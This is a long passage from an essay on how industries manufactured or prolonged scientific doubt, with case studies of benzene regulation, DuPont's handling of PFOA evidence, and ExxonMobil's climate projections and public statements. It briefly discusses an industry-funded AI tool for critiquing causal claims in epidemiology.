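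OSHA did not consistently follow its own theory that every dose of benzene was dangerous. Under that theory, workers breathing less than 0.5 ppm were also at risk, yet OSHA exempted their employers from providing medical examinations because the benefit would not justify the cost. Some unions had argued that certain industries could get well below 1 ppm, but OSHA chose a uniform limit, largely because it was easier to administer.

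OSHA estimated that its benzene rule would require $266 million of investment, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that, and would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers. The initial cost was $1,390 for each worker in the rubber industry and $82,000 for each worker in the refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that the rule would prevent at most two deaths every six years. If that was right, the recurring costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented, and the money might have saved more people elsewhere.

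But OSHA could also have used the witness's figure to support its case. Two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers is 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or one worker in 2,000. Many of those workers breathed far less than the legal limit of 10 ppm, so the risk at that limit would have been higher, perhaps close to Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA rejected the estimate as too low and said that it could not produce one of its own. A rough calculation with its assumptions explained might have met the Court's test. Marshall wrote that if the Court would accept a very rough estimate, OSHA could issue exactly the same rule again.

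Scientists also had honest doubts at the time. Rushton and Alderson (1981), in *A case-control study to investigate the association between exposure to benzene*, examined leukaemia deaths among men at eight British oil refineries and found no overall excess. Men with medium or high benzene exposure seemed to be at greater risk than those with low exposure, but the difference only approached statistical significance.

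### The 1987 rule and the deaths from delay

OSHA took seven years to issue the same limit again. In 1986, when unions took the Labor Department to court, the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed, but the legal limit was still 10 ppm. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) cut it to 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day, effective 10 December 1987.

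The evidence had improved by then. *Benzene and leukemia*, published the same year, grouped workers by cumulative exposure, which is the concentration they breathed multiplied by the number of years of exposure. A worker who breathed 10 ppm for 40 years had a cumulative exposure of 400 ppm-years.

| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Leukaemia deaths compared with the number expected |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.1 times |
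| 40 to 199 | 3.2 times |
| 200 to 399 | 11.9 times |
| 400 or more | 66.4 times |

A worker who spent a whole career at the old legal limit would be in the bottom row. The individual figures are imprecise because leukaemia is rare, but the steady rise with exposure is hard to explain by chance. For all the workers together, the rate was 3.4 times the expected one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.4.

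OSHA now concluded that workers faced a significant risk. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the workplace health magazine The Synergist, the agency predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, ten times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm because it judged that industry could not feasibly go lower.

In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine estimated how many deaths the delay would cause. They combined the numbers of workers exposed to benzene in seven types of job, 238,000 people in all, with leukaemia rates at different doses from three earlier studies. They assumed that a lower or shorter exposure would cause proportionately fewer deaths. They calculated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between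 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. Deaths from aplastic anaemia and lymphoma would probably add to the total.

At the industry witness's rate, three workers would have died over the same nine years. The Mount Sinai estimate is 10 to 160 times higher. It assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, which the industry disputed, and it includes some 370 workers who breathed more than 10 ppm. Their exposure already exceeded the old limit, so a stricter one might not have helped them. Yet even 30 deaths would change the balance of costs and benefits. By OSHA's figures, the rule would have cost about $730 million over those nine years. If it had prevented every death in the Mount Sinai estimate, the cost would have been between $1.5 million and $24 million per death prevented.

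The industry was responsible for only part of the delay. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023) blames the API for delaying the rule in court for nearly a decade, but the Supreme Court decided that case in July 1980. OSHA took most of the remaining years to write a new rule.

Marshall predicted that the Court would eventually abandon its significant-risk test, but OSHA still applied it in a 2025 notice. The year after the benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to add a requirement that OSHA weigh costs against benefits, and upheld its limits on cotton dust. The significant-risk test could still block a rule by itself. When OSHA later considered the dust in cottonseed mills, every medical expert recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to gather the evidence needed to estimate the risk accurately. OSHA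 found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Disputes about dose

The legal question was now how large the risk was at a given exposure, so the petrochemical industry had reason to study doses. By 1990 the API and several oil companies had started a benzene research programme. Minutes from 1992 describe its aim as research "most useful in improving risk assessment and influencing regulation", according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom.

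Changing the estimate of past exposure changes the risk estimate. Suppose a factory's workers breathed 50 ppm of benzene and 50 in every 1,000 died as a result. If risk is proportional to dose, each ppm adds one death per 1,000 workers. If a new analysis raises the exposure estimate to 100 ppm, the number of deaths stays the same, but the estimated risk per ppm falls by half, and so does the estimated risk at any given exposure limit.

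Several teams made such estimates for the Ohio plants. They had few air samples from the early years, so they had to judge what each job had been like decades before, and they reached different figures for the risk to the same workers. In 1992 a group led by Dennis Paustenbach, a consultant, put the exposures higher than government scientists had. An estimate like this can be self-serving and still be right. The 1977 interim report had put the exposures too low, and correcting it improved the science.

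Researchers can also argue about the shape of the dose-response curve, which relates dose to risk. Suppose 100 ppm kills 100 workers in 1,000. If risk falls in proportion to dose, 10 ppm kills 10 in 1,000 and 1 ppm kills one. If risk falls with the square of the dose, 10 ppm kills only one in 1,000 and 1 ppm kills one in 100,000. If there is a safe threshold at 10 ppm, neither dose kills anyone. All three curves fit the deaths at 100 ppm, so researchers cannot tell which is right by studying only heavily exposed workers. Under the Court's test, though, the choice of curve could decide whether OSHA was allowed to act.

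### The Shanghai study

In 1997 the US government's National Cancer Institute (NCI) published a large study of workers exposed to benzene in Shanghai. It linked benzene to two diseases besides leukaemia: non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and myelodysplastic syndrome (MDS), a cancer of the bone marrow. According to its lead author, Richard Hayes, it also found that doses as low as OSHA's limit could have these effects. A second NCI study, in 2004, found that Chinese shoemakers exposed to benzene below the limit had fewer white blood cells than unexposed workers.

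The API paid Otto Wong, an epidemiologist with long-standing ties to the oil industry, $25,000 to review the 1997 study, and he called its findings unreliable. In 2000 the EPA decided not to use the study to estimate benzene's cancer risk because its own staff thought some of the methods might be questionable. The EPA therefore saw some merit in Wong's objections, whatever the API's reasons for paying him.

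Five oil companies (BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell) then paid for a rival study in the same city, with Wong and the pathologist Richard Irons in charge. Environmental News Network's *Petroleum Industry Funds Challenge to Benzene Study* reported an agreement to spend more than $27 million, and the budget later passed $35 million. A 2001 fundraising document listed "expected" results. One was that current workplace limits "do not create a significant risk", the wording of the Court's test. Another was that the study would refute benzene's link to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The sponsors' communications committee wanted the public to believe that the study had nothing to do with lawsuits, although other documents gave lawsuits as a reason to fund it.

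These documents are strong evidence of motive but weaker evidence that anyone distorted the results. Irons and Wong deny any bias. Two panels of outside experts reviewed the work, and their members say nobody tried to silence them. But the sponsors reviewed draft papers until 2005. Dow, a chemical company with its own interest in the outcome, declined to contribute, and its head of epidemiology later testified that the company feared the study could be biased.

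Some of the results went against the sponsors' interests. The study confirmed that benzene causes MDS and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), and one of its papers supported a refrigeration repairman's lawsuit against a paint company over a rare type of AML. ExxonMobil cut its own workplace limit to 0.5 ppm after a study it sponsored in 2012 found harm below the legal limit.

The industry's lawyers relied most on the finding that benzene was significantly linked to only some subtypes of these diseases. Irons testified that just two of about 20 subtypes of AML showed a significant association, and that the subtype that killed John Thompson, a Texas carpenter who had washed his hands and tools in benzene, was not one of them. That trial ended without a verdict. A study that divides 200 patients among 20 subtypes has about ten of each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Hayes similarly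 objected that finding no association with one subtype does not rule out benzene as a cause of it.

*Occupational exposure to benzene and mortality risk of lymphohaematopoietic cancers* (Ge, Spoerri and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, treats benzene's link with acute myeloid leukaemia as established but describes mixed results for other blood cancers. OSHA's limit was still 1 ppm in 2023, although the government's research institute for workplace safety recommends 0.1 ppm. In Europe, Transport & Environment's *How Concawe, a research group created by BP, Shell and ExxonMobil* (2023) accuses an oil industry research body of helping to resist tighter limits. Transport & Environment campaigns against fossil fuels, so it is a party to the dispute.

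### Asbestos and the 2016 reform

Congress can amend the statute that the Court interpreted. Stevens pointed out that some laws on toxic substances put the burden of proof on whoever opposes a rule.

The old chemicals law placed an even heavier burden on regulators than the benzene test did. The EPA lost its asbestos ban in 1991 partly because of the law's "least burdensome" requirement, as the judges held that the agency had not properly ruled out milder measures. An opponent could therefore concede that a substance was harmful and still win by arguing about the alternatives.

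Congress removed that requirement in 2016. According to ProPublica, the new deadlines gave the EPA about three years to assess each high-priority chemical and two more to finish a rule. Asbestos was among the first ten, but the new ban still took eight years. ProPublica also reports that the bill began as a company-friendly text and that many public health advocates opposed it. According to *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a brief from the environmental group NRDC, the government has since been "revisiting" the phase-out. A better legal test makes it easier for an agency to act, but only if the agency is willing to.

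### An AI tool for challenging causal claims

In 2025 The Daily Climate's *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* reported that Tony Cox, a risk analyst and former Trump adviser, was developing an AI tool to review epidemiological studies and separate correlation from causation. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby group, was funding it. Cox has argued that AI can already help authors, and perhaps reviewers and editors, check whether a paper's causal claims are sound.

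Critics fear that the tool will automate the industry's old tactics and cast doubt on the harm from pollutants such as fine particles in the air. Cox has a point that some papers claim more than their data support. But researchers can almost never rule out every other explanation when they study people outside an experiment, so a tool that looks for gaps will find some in nearly any study, including a correct one. A language model could also critique every study in a field for a small fraction of the $25,000 that the API paid for Wong's review of one study.

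Whether the tool improves the science depends on which studies people run it on. Using it on both the Shanghai study's subtype findings and the NCI's work could expose weaknesses in both. If people used it only on studies that threatened the sponsor, readers would see a long list of flaws on one side and none on the other, even if every criticism was accurate. Other researchers are using AI to look at funding instead. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for industry ties in cancer research on benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame.

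## PFAS chemicals and evidence held by the manufacturer

Manufacturers held most of the evidence on PFAS, and for decades outsiders had too little data even to start a dispute. In the benzene dispute, by contrast, the two sides argued mostly over studies that both could read.

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down, owing to their strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, rainwear, food packaging and firefighting foam. About 10,000 exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS* (2026).

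3M, known for the fabric protector Scotchgard, and DuPont, known for Teflon, made most of the PFAS produced in the United States. From 1951 DuPont bought a PFAS called PFOA from 3M and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA often appears in company documents as C8. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River.

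### What the companies found and what they said

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared 39 internal company documents from 1961 to 2006 with the published research. They found 66 papers on the toxicity of PFAS from before 1980 and more than 2,500 from 2002 to 2020. The table lists some of the companies' findings alongside what the companies did with them or said at about the same time.

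| Year | Finding inside the companies | What they did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers, even at low doses | DuPont's chief toxicologist advised handling them "with extreme care"; DuPont did not publish the finding |
| 1970 | PFOA was "highly toxic when inhaled" | DuPont kept this confidential |
| 1978–81 | Many DuPont workers had raised liver enzymes | A 1980 staff memo compared PFOA's toxicity to that of table salt |
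| 1981 | PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies, and two babies had birth defects | DuPont moved women away from PFOA but did not tell staff or the government about the results |
| 1984–91 | PFOA was in local tap water, by 1987 above DuPont's own guideline | A 1991 draft press release said PFOA had "no known toxic or ill health effects in humans" at the levels detected |

DuPont could play down the liver results without falsifying anything. Workers near the Teflon process had raised liver enzymes almost four times as often as workers elsewhere in the company. DuPont sent the samples to two laboratories, which found similar trends but defined "normal" differently. DuPont chose the wider range, which classified most of the worrying results as normal, and reported "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem caused by the work.

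The birth defects are harder to interpret. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, count seven monitored babies, while Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies. Two cases in so small a group cannot prove that PFOA caused the defects. But if about 3 in 100 babies have a serious defect without exposure, only about one in 60 groups of seven would have two or more cases by chance. Both affected babies had eye defects, which 3M had just reported in the young of exposed rats. Under DuPont's own guidelines, a rate of 20 per cent was considered alarming.

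Gaber and colleagues contrast these results with a staff briefing in which DuPont wrote that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". But the briefing dates from April 1981, and the EPA later calculated that DuPont had the blood results from June onward, so the statement may have been true when DuPont made it. The stronger criticism is that DuPont did not tell its workers about the results when they came in.

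The 1970 document describes PFOA's general toxicity. Outside researchers were publishing evidence of liver damage in animals by the 1980s, so the companies were one or two decades ahead on that point. Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew PFOA was toxic forty years before public health researchers did, but the public finding forty years later linked PFOA to specific human diseases.

They conclude that the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt, but companies can also use silence to prolong uncertainty. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a study showing fluorochemicals in workers' blood and reporting no ill effects. The next year, DuPont withheld the birth results. This looks like selective publication, which means releasing favourable results and withholding unfavourable ones, although two different companies made the choices.

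Gaber and colleagues found no evidence in the 39 documents that the companies paid for favourable research. But the documents came from a lawyer suing DuPont, so the sample is neither complete nor neutral. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that describe a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

### The duty to report substantial risk

PFOA was already in use when Congress passed the chemicals law in 1976, so it could stay in use without a safety review. The EPA needed evidence before it could order tests, and hardly anyone outside the two companies had it. Section 8(e) of the law was supposed to help. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows the agency already has the information.

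Evidence-seeking rules make companies test, record or disclose. This one requires only disclosure. A company that never studies its chemical has nothing to report, and a company that does study it can decide that the risk is real but not "substantial". In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that reported old findings late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

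The EPA learned about the 1981 blood results only in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, sent it the company's documents. The agency began a case against DuPont in 2004 that grew to eight alleged violations. Daily fines for withholding the blood results alone could have added up to $183.8 million. The EPA settled all eight allegations for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on environmental projects.

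The EPA explained in a memo why it had settled for so much less. A judge might have found that the missing data had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut the maximum fine for those results to $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that a five-year time limit ruled out most or all of the fines.

The EPA said the penalty was the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case (EPA, 2005). DuPont took in $1 billion a year from products that depended on PFOA, so the full $16.5 million equaled about six days of that revenue. Even the maximum fine of $25,000 a day came to only $9 million a year, while DuPont's managers had estimated in 1984 that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The case had some effect on other companies, since the EPA received significantly more reports after filing it.

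### What delay was worth to DuPont

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in it. Senior managers met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, burning the waste, and carrying on as before. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales calculated whether this decision made financial sense. They put the lifetime cost of the incinerator at about $19 million in 1984 money. DuPont later paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements, medical monitoring and research, nearly all of it between 2005 and 2017. A company can invest money until it has to pay, so a late payment costs less than an early one. Using the 1984 interest rate on US Treasury bills, 9.8 per cent, Shapira and Zingales valued the payments at about $100 million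 in 1984. The incinerator was therefore worth its cost to shareholders only if the chance of getting caught was above 19 per cent. By the same method, the EPA settlement was worth about $2 million in 1984.

These figures depend heavily on the interest rate. At 5 per cent, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984. The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have prevented all of the later claims, although the plant had been releasing PFOA since 1951. No document shows how likely the managers thought they were to get caught. Still, the incinerator was clearly worth building for the neighbours, because Shapira and Zingales put the harm to their health at $369 million or more.

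### The companies' account

DuPont said it had settled with the EPA "without any admission of liability", according to the trade publication ENR. It maintained that the 1981 blood results were "merely confirmatory" because it had already given the EPA similar data from animals. This defence is weak because regulators often cannot tell whether an animal result applies to people, and the EPA had no human data on this point. DuPont also left the results out in 1997, when the EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA.

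DuPont had a better defence for not reporting the contaminated drinking water. It argued that, under the 1991 programme for late reports, the EPA had waived its right to penalise such cases. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of one of the programme's documents, and the EPA conceded that it might have recovered nothing on that charge.

Managers may also have believed that low doses were safe. The memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", though Shapira and Zingales note that the memo omits key findings. They concede that the documents show real uncertainty about the size of the harm and no clear decision to hurt anyone. Some published research was also reassuring. A 1993 study found no increase in deaths from liver disease, and a 1996 study that 3M funded found no clinical liver damage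 in exposed men.

But DuPont also turned down a chance to reduce the uncertainty. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, but executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### The C8 Science Panel

DuPont eventually paid for such a study, after people sued. In the 1990s the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, hired Bilott and sued the company. Bilott found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents. Residents with contaminated drinking water then brought a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, and a West Virginia court approved a settlement in February 2005.

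The two sides left the scientific question to a panel of three epidemiologists. Lawyers for the residents and DuPont chose the members together, according to West Virginia University's *Science Panel*. Bilott's team used $70 million from the settlement to collect data, offering each resident $400 for a blood sample and an interview. In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people took part. The panel estimated people's exposure to PFOA, checked whether each disease became more common as exposure rose, and considered whether chance could explain the pattern.

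The panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" between PFOA and each disease, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. That is the usual standard of proof in civil cases, so the panel could answer without being certain. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* gives the full definition of "probable link".

If the panel found a link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could no longer dispute that PFOA was capable of causing it, and if the panel found no link, residents gave up their claims for that disease. DuPont could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness, because a link established only "general causation", according to slides published by the National Academies. Residents also could not sue over their illnesses until the study ended, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case*.

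By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. It found none with 19 other cancers, adult-onset diabetes, coronary artery disease or ordinary high blood pressure. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) also found no probable link with rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, type 1 diabetes, Crohn's disease or multiple sclerosis. *PFAS Environmental Pollution and Antioxidant Responses* adds liver disease, Parkinson's disease and learning disabilities in children to the conditions without a link. Birth defects, the concern that led to the 1981 tests, are not among the six either.

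The mixed results suggest that the panel was not working for either side. DuPont paid for the research but did not control the questions or the publication of the answers. The company could no longer avoid the findings by delaying, and in 2017 it settled about 3,500 claims for $670.7 million.

Scientists still disagree about some of the links between PFOA and disease. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans, partly on the basis of animal and laboratory evidence, but *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* argues that newer studies cast doubt on the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease. The settlement gave the residents an answer they could use in court without requiring every scientist to agree.

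Other communities would find this hard to copy. Shapira and Zingales attribute the outcome to several unlikely events, including unusually frank emails from a DuPont lawyer and a new West Virginia rule that let people recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The panel also took about seven years to study one chemical. By 2013 DuPont had replaced PFOA with another PFAS, GenX, whose long-term effects on people were largely unknown.

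### Limits on PFAS in late 2026

The EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water in April 2024. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, another widely used PFAS, and 10 parts per trillion each for three others, including GenX. A further limit covers mixtures. DuPont's original guideline for PFOA in the community's water was 1 part per billion, 250 times the current limit. When tests exceeded that guideline, DuPont raised it to 150 parts per billion.

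In May 2026 the EPA proposed giving water suppliers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. It also proposed removing the other PFAS limits, for reasons that *PFAS Regulation Changes Raise Water Safety Concerns* (Jones, 2026) describes as procedural. Neither proposal was final by 21 November. Two former EPA officials say the Trump administration has stalled a survey of which industries release PFAS in their wastewater, according to PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026). Without it, regulators will find it harder to know which industries to regulate.

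The European Union already restricts some PFAS, and limits on their use in food packaging took effect in August 2026. On 19 November a committee of its chemicals agency backed a much broader restriction, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) predicts legislation in early 2027. European law generally makes companies responsible for the safety of their chemicals, but five national authorities still had to gather the evidence for this restriction. The formal evaluation then took almost five and a half years, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states do not check whether companies obey the existing PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

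## Fossil fuels and the dispute over climate science

DuPont could measure PFOA in its workers' blood. Oil companies that studied climate change around 1980 had no such evidence of harm, because most of the harm had not happened yet. Their scientists had to project how much the world would warm. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened yet either.

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so it builds up, and temperatures keep rising for as long as people keep burning these fuels.

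### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon began studying global warming in the late 1970s and merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested every warming projection they could find in the company's records from 1977 to 2003. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 projections. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic co-authors, and the scientists had taken the other four from outside research.

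Supran and colleagues compared each projection with actual temperatures up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate by this measure.

A projection can fail this test even if the modeller understood the climate perfectly, because people may burn more or less fuel than the modeller assumed. A second test therefore compared projected and observed warming for a given increase in trapped heat. Twelve of the 16 projections passed. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same projection. When Supran and colleagues counted each set once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second.

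On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04. Academic and government scientists projected 0.19°C, give or take 0.03.

A vague projection passes these tests more easily than a precise one. Exxon's best-known projection, from 1982, narrowly failed the first test, partly because it had no margin of error. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of predicting no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent. The 1982 projection scored 82. Exxon's projections averaged 67, so their typical error was about a third of the error from predicting no warming. Independent projections averaged 69, and those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66.

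These scores rely on hindsight, since executives in 1982 could not have known which projections would prove accurate. The margins of error that company scientists gave at the time are better evidence of what Exxon knew. They averaged 21 per cent either way, compared with 16 per cent for independent academics, and they excluded zero human-caused warming. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against public temperature records.

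### What the company said in public

In a 1988 internal memo, Exxon's position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues compared the company's later public statements with its own research.

| Year | Public statement | Earlier work by company scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Lee Raymond, the chief executive, questioned whether the Earth was really warming and recalled predictions of a new ice age | In 1977 James Black showed Exxon's managers a graph in which carbon dioxide made the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years |
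| 1999 | Raymond said projections came from "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation" | The company had been building such models since the early 1980s, and one of its scientists called them "state of the art" |
| 2004 | ExxonMobil said uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change | Reports from 1979 to 1985 predicted that the human role would become detectable around 2000 |
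| 2015 | Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450 | By the 1982 projection, the higher level would add 1.3°C |

Some of these statements were partly true. A few scientists in the 1970s did predict cooling, but only in about 14 per cent of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977. Tillerson could have meant the effects on rainfall or storms in particular places, which are much harder to project than average global temperature. But Raymond's description of the models as speculation is hard to reconcile with his own company's work.

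### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition lobbied on behalf of oil, car, mining, manufacturing and electricity companies against limits on greenhouse gases. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, drafted a guide to climate change for the group. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied".

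Bernstein also reviewed the "contrarian theories" of scientists including Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen. He thought these theories raised interesting questions but offered no convincing argument against the standard account of warming. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry*, the science committee removed this part of the draft before publication. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* recounts that the coalition cited both Michaels and Lindzen in its public bulletin that same month and promoted natural warming as a likely explanation. The draft came to light years later through car dealers' lawsuits against state emission rules.

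The coalition's conduct closely fits the definition of manufactured doubt. Its own expert had answered the contrarian theories, but the coalition withheld that answer and kept promoting them. Bernstein's draft also described real uncertainties, and the coalition's conduct would be harder to criticise if it had published only those.

In its second assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded for the first time that people were having a discernible influence on the climate. *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes a major, organised attack on the assessment by the coalition and several contrarian scientists. They singled out Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence, and accused him of improperly changing the text after a meeting in Madrid. Santer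 had made the changes in response to comments from governments and other scientists, as the IPCC expected its authors to do. The dispute drew attention away from the chapter's evidence and towards Santer's editing.

### The 1998 communications plan

In April 1998 The New York Times obtained a draft plan by the American Petroleum Institute. The institute had convened a group that included representatives of Exxon, Chevron and The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, the front group that Philip Morris had created five years earlier. The group wanted to turn opinion against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that would have required rich countries to cut their emissions.

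The group wrote that it would achieve victory when ordinary citizens and the media recognised the uncertainties in climate science and this recognition became part of the "conventional wisdom". It proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, and to supply material to journalists, schools and members of Congress.

Climate science had real uncertainties in 1998, and the plan does not prove that the group that drafted it thought otherwise. But the plan defined success by how uncertain people felt, regardless of what further research might find. If a new study had settled an important question in 1999, anyone pursuing this goal would have had a reason to keep the public from noticing. The plan was a draft when it leaked, and the institute said it had not approved the plan, so it is better evidence of what the group wanted than of what the industry did.

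### Three claims about uncertainty

Public arguments over climate change often mixed three claims: that scientists were unsure whether or how much the world was warming, that they were unsure whether people were the cause, and that governments should therefore wait. The IPCC's successive assessments show how much support the first two claims had at different times.

| Assessment | Is the world warming? | Are people the cause? |
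|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Yes, by 0.3 to 0.6°C over a century | Possibly; the warming could still be natural |
| 1995 | Yes | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence |
| 2001 | Yes, by about 0.6°C | Likely the cause of most recent warming |
| 2007 | "Unequivocal" | Very likely, meaning a probability above 90 per cent |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | Unequivocal |

Doubt about the human cause was therefore reasonable in 1990 and still respectable in 1995. Doubt about the warming itself had some support in the 1990s, because satellites seemed to show much less of it than thermometers on the ground. Scientists later traced much of the difference to errors in the satellite analysis. By 2013, when Tillerson said there were uncertainties about the "principal drivers" of climate change, doubt about the human cause had almost no scientific support. Scientists are still uncertain how much the world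 will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, though they have narrowed the range.

The third claim does not follow from the first two, even when they are true. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming, so that 3°C does 9 units of damage. If scientists instead think 2°C and 4°C are equally likely, the expected damage is the average of 4 and 16 units, which is 10. The uncertainty increases the expected damage and so strengthens the case for acting.

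Waiting can still be the right choice. If clean energy will soon be much cheaper, a short delay might save a lot of money and do little harm. Some economists argued in the 1990s for starting with small emissions cuts. But an argument for delay requires an estimate of the harm from waiting, which people who said only that the science was uncertain did not give.

### Why forecasts are easy to doubt

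Tobacco companies had to explain away deaths that were already occurring, but when the harm lies in the future, a company can truthfully say that nobody has proved the forecast. Supran and colleagues needed 37 years of temperature records to check the 1982 projection, and carbon dioxide kept building up in the air during those years.

In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists predicted when human-caused warming would stand out from natural fluctuations. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC first reported a human influence in 1995. When Exxon decided in 1988 to stress uncertainty, its scientists expected clear proof of human-caused warming to take about another twelve years, so the lack of proof at that point was not evidence against their forecasts.

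Delay also makes the problem harder to fix. Company studies estimated that the world could emit between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 and still limit warming to about 2°C. Suppose the limit is 500 billion tonnes and the world emits 10 billion a year. If countries start cutting at once, by the same amount each year, they can take 100 years to reach zero. If they first wait 20 years, they will have used up 200 billion tonnes and will have only 60 years left to reach zero.

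Scientists can test a climate model before the disaster it forecasts by checking whether it reproduces past climates or predicts smaller events. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, Hansen's team used a climate model to predict that the dust and gas would cool the world by about half a degree. The cooling came the next year. One such success cannot show that a projection for 2100 is right, but it makes the model harder to dismiss as speculation.

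### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil denies that it concealed what it knew. When Supran and colleagues published their study, the company replied that people who say "Exxon knew" reach the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a 2019 trial in which New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors. The judge ruled for ExxonMobil and praised its staff for their diligence. But that case was about how ExxonMobil accounted for the future cost of climate rules, and the judge did not decide whether the company had misled the public about the science.

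The company's claim that it published its research is better supported. Five of the 12 documents in which Supran and colleagues found projections were peer-reviewed papers, and outside scientists were reaching the same results. Exxon therefore had no secret evidence that could have settled the question, unlike DuPont with its blood tests. The stronger charge is that Exxon's executives told the public something different from what its scientists told each other and wrote in journals that few people read.

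ExxonMobil has also objected that critics compare Exxon's research with advertisements from Mobil, a separate company until 1999. This objection is fair for some of the earlier evidence, but it does not apply to Raymond, who ran Exxon before the merger and ExxonMobil after it, or to the statements the merged company made until at least 2013.

### How much the campaign delayed policy

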